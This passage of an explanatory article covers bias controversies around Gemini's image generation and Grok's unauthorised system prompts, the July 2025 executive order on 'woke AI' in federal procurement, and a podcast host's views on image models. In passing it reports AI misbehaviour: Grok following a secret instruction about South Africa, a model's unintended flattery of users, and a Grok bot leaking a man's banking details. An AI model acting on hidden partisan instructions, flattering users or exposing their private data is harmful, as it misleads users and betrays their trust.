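Critics of each company also used arguments made against the other. In its subtitle, 404 Media called language models "reflections of the people who program them", nearly the same words a former Google researcher had used against Gemini. The phrase fits the unauthorised Grok prompts better than Gemini, because in those cases one person's decision shaped the answers more or less directly.

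The February 2025 case is the only one in which users found the instruction itself rather than its effects. At the time, Babuschkin defended xAI's openness in a post he later deleted: "We do not protect our system prompts for a reason". But in July, Willison reported that Grok 4 Heavy, the version for xAI's most expensive subscription, was protected against revealing its prompt.

### The executive order on "woke AI"

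President Trump's executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, signed on 23 July 2025, refers to Gemini's pictures without naming Google. It describes a major AI model that changed the race or sex of historical figures, "including the Pope, the Founding Fathers, and Vikings". It also mentions a model that refused to make pictures celebrating the achievements of white people but made them for other races. The order attributes the historical pictures to training that put diversity ahead of accuracy, but the public evidence points to how Google handled requests before they reached the image model.

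The order sets two principles for large language models that federal agencies buy. "Truth-seeking" requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully and prioritize historical accuracy. "Ideological neutrality" forbids developers from intentionally building partisan judgements into a model's answers, unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. Vendors can meet the second requirement by disclosing system prompts, specifications or test results, and agencies should avoid demanding a model's weights (the numbers that training produces) where practicable. A vendor that breaks the terms and fails to fix the problem can lose the contract and have to pay for the model's removal.

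The order's exception for judgements that users can see fits a case like Grok's in May. An agency could object to a secret instruction about South Africa, but the neutrality principle might permit the same instruction in a published prompt, though it could still violate the truth-seeking principle. The flattery in November is harder to address, because a vendor can disclose its whole prompt and still supply a model with a bias that nobody intended. Because the order emphasises intent, the truth-seeking principle is largely the only one that applies to such a model, and it is of little use on matters of opinion.

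The White House's budget office turned the order into purchasing rules in December 2025 and gave agencies until March 2026 to update their procedures. Vendors must provide documents such as an acceptable-use policy and a model card, which describes how a model works and its limits. They must also give users a way to report answers that break the principles. These requirements are mostly paperwork and disclosure, and are much milder than the order's title suggests.

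### What Roy said about image models in 2026

Roy talks about image and video generation at some length in the transcript of Big Technology Podcast's *Why OpenAI Killed Sora, Did Apple Just Save Siri?, Meta's Big Loss* (28 March 2026). The episode followed OpenAI's decision to close Sora, its video product, and Roy was surprised that the company was giving up the field entirely. He said he spent his days talking to marketing people in retail and consumer goods, who were still very interested in AI video, and that Google's model Veo seemed to be becoming the industry standard.

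He also judged image tools by whether people could use them for work. Companies need diagrams as well as funny images, he said, and "it's still visual communication in many ways". He recalled testing every generative AI tool he could find in 2023, when image models still drew people with six fingers. Kantrowitz called Nano Banana a huge asset for Google, and Roy wondered whether Google might come to dominate consumer image and video generation. In this exchange, he did not mention the race or sex of the people in the pictures.

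Roy predicted that more companies would customise AI models or train their own, instead of just sending requests to OpenAI or Anthropic. He acknowledged having a stake in this, since his employer, Writer, has its own family of models. If he is right, many more companies will make the kind of decision that Google made for Gemini. For example, a retailer that adapts a model to produce advertisements will have to choose whom to show when the request doesn't specify.

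Big Technology Podcast's more recent topics concern what AI systems do on a user's behalf. On 9 October 2026 it listed as topics an assistant that booked the wrong doctor and a Grok bot that leaked a man's banking details. Two weeks later Roy and Kantrowitz discussed Pichai again, this time over whether he put products or models first.
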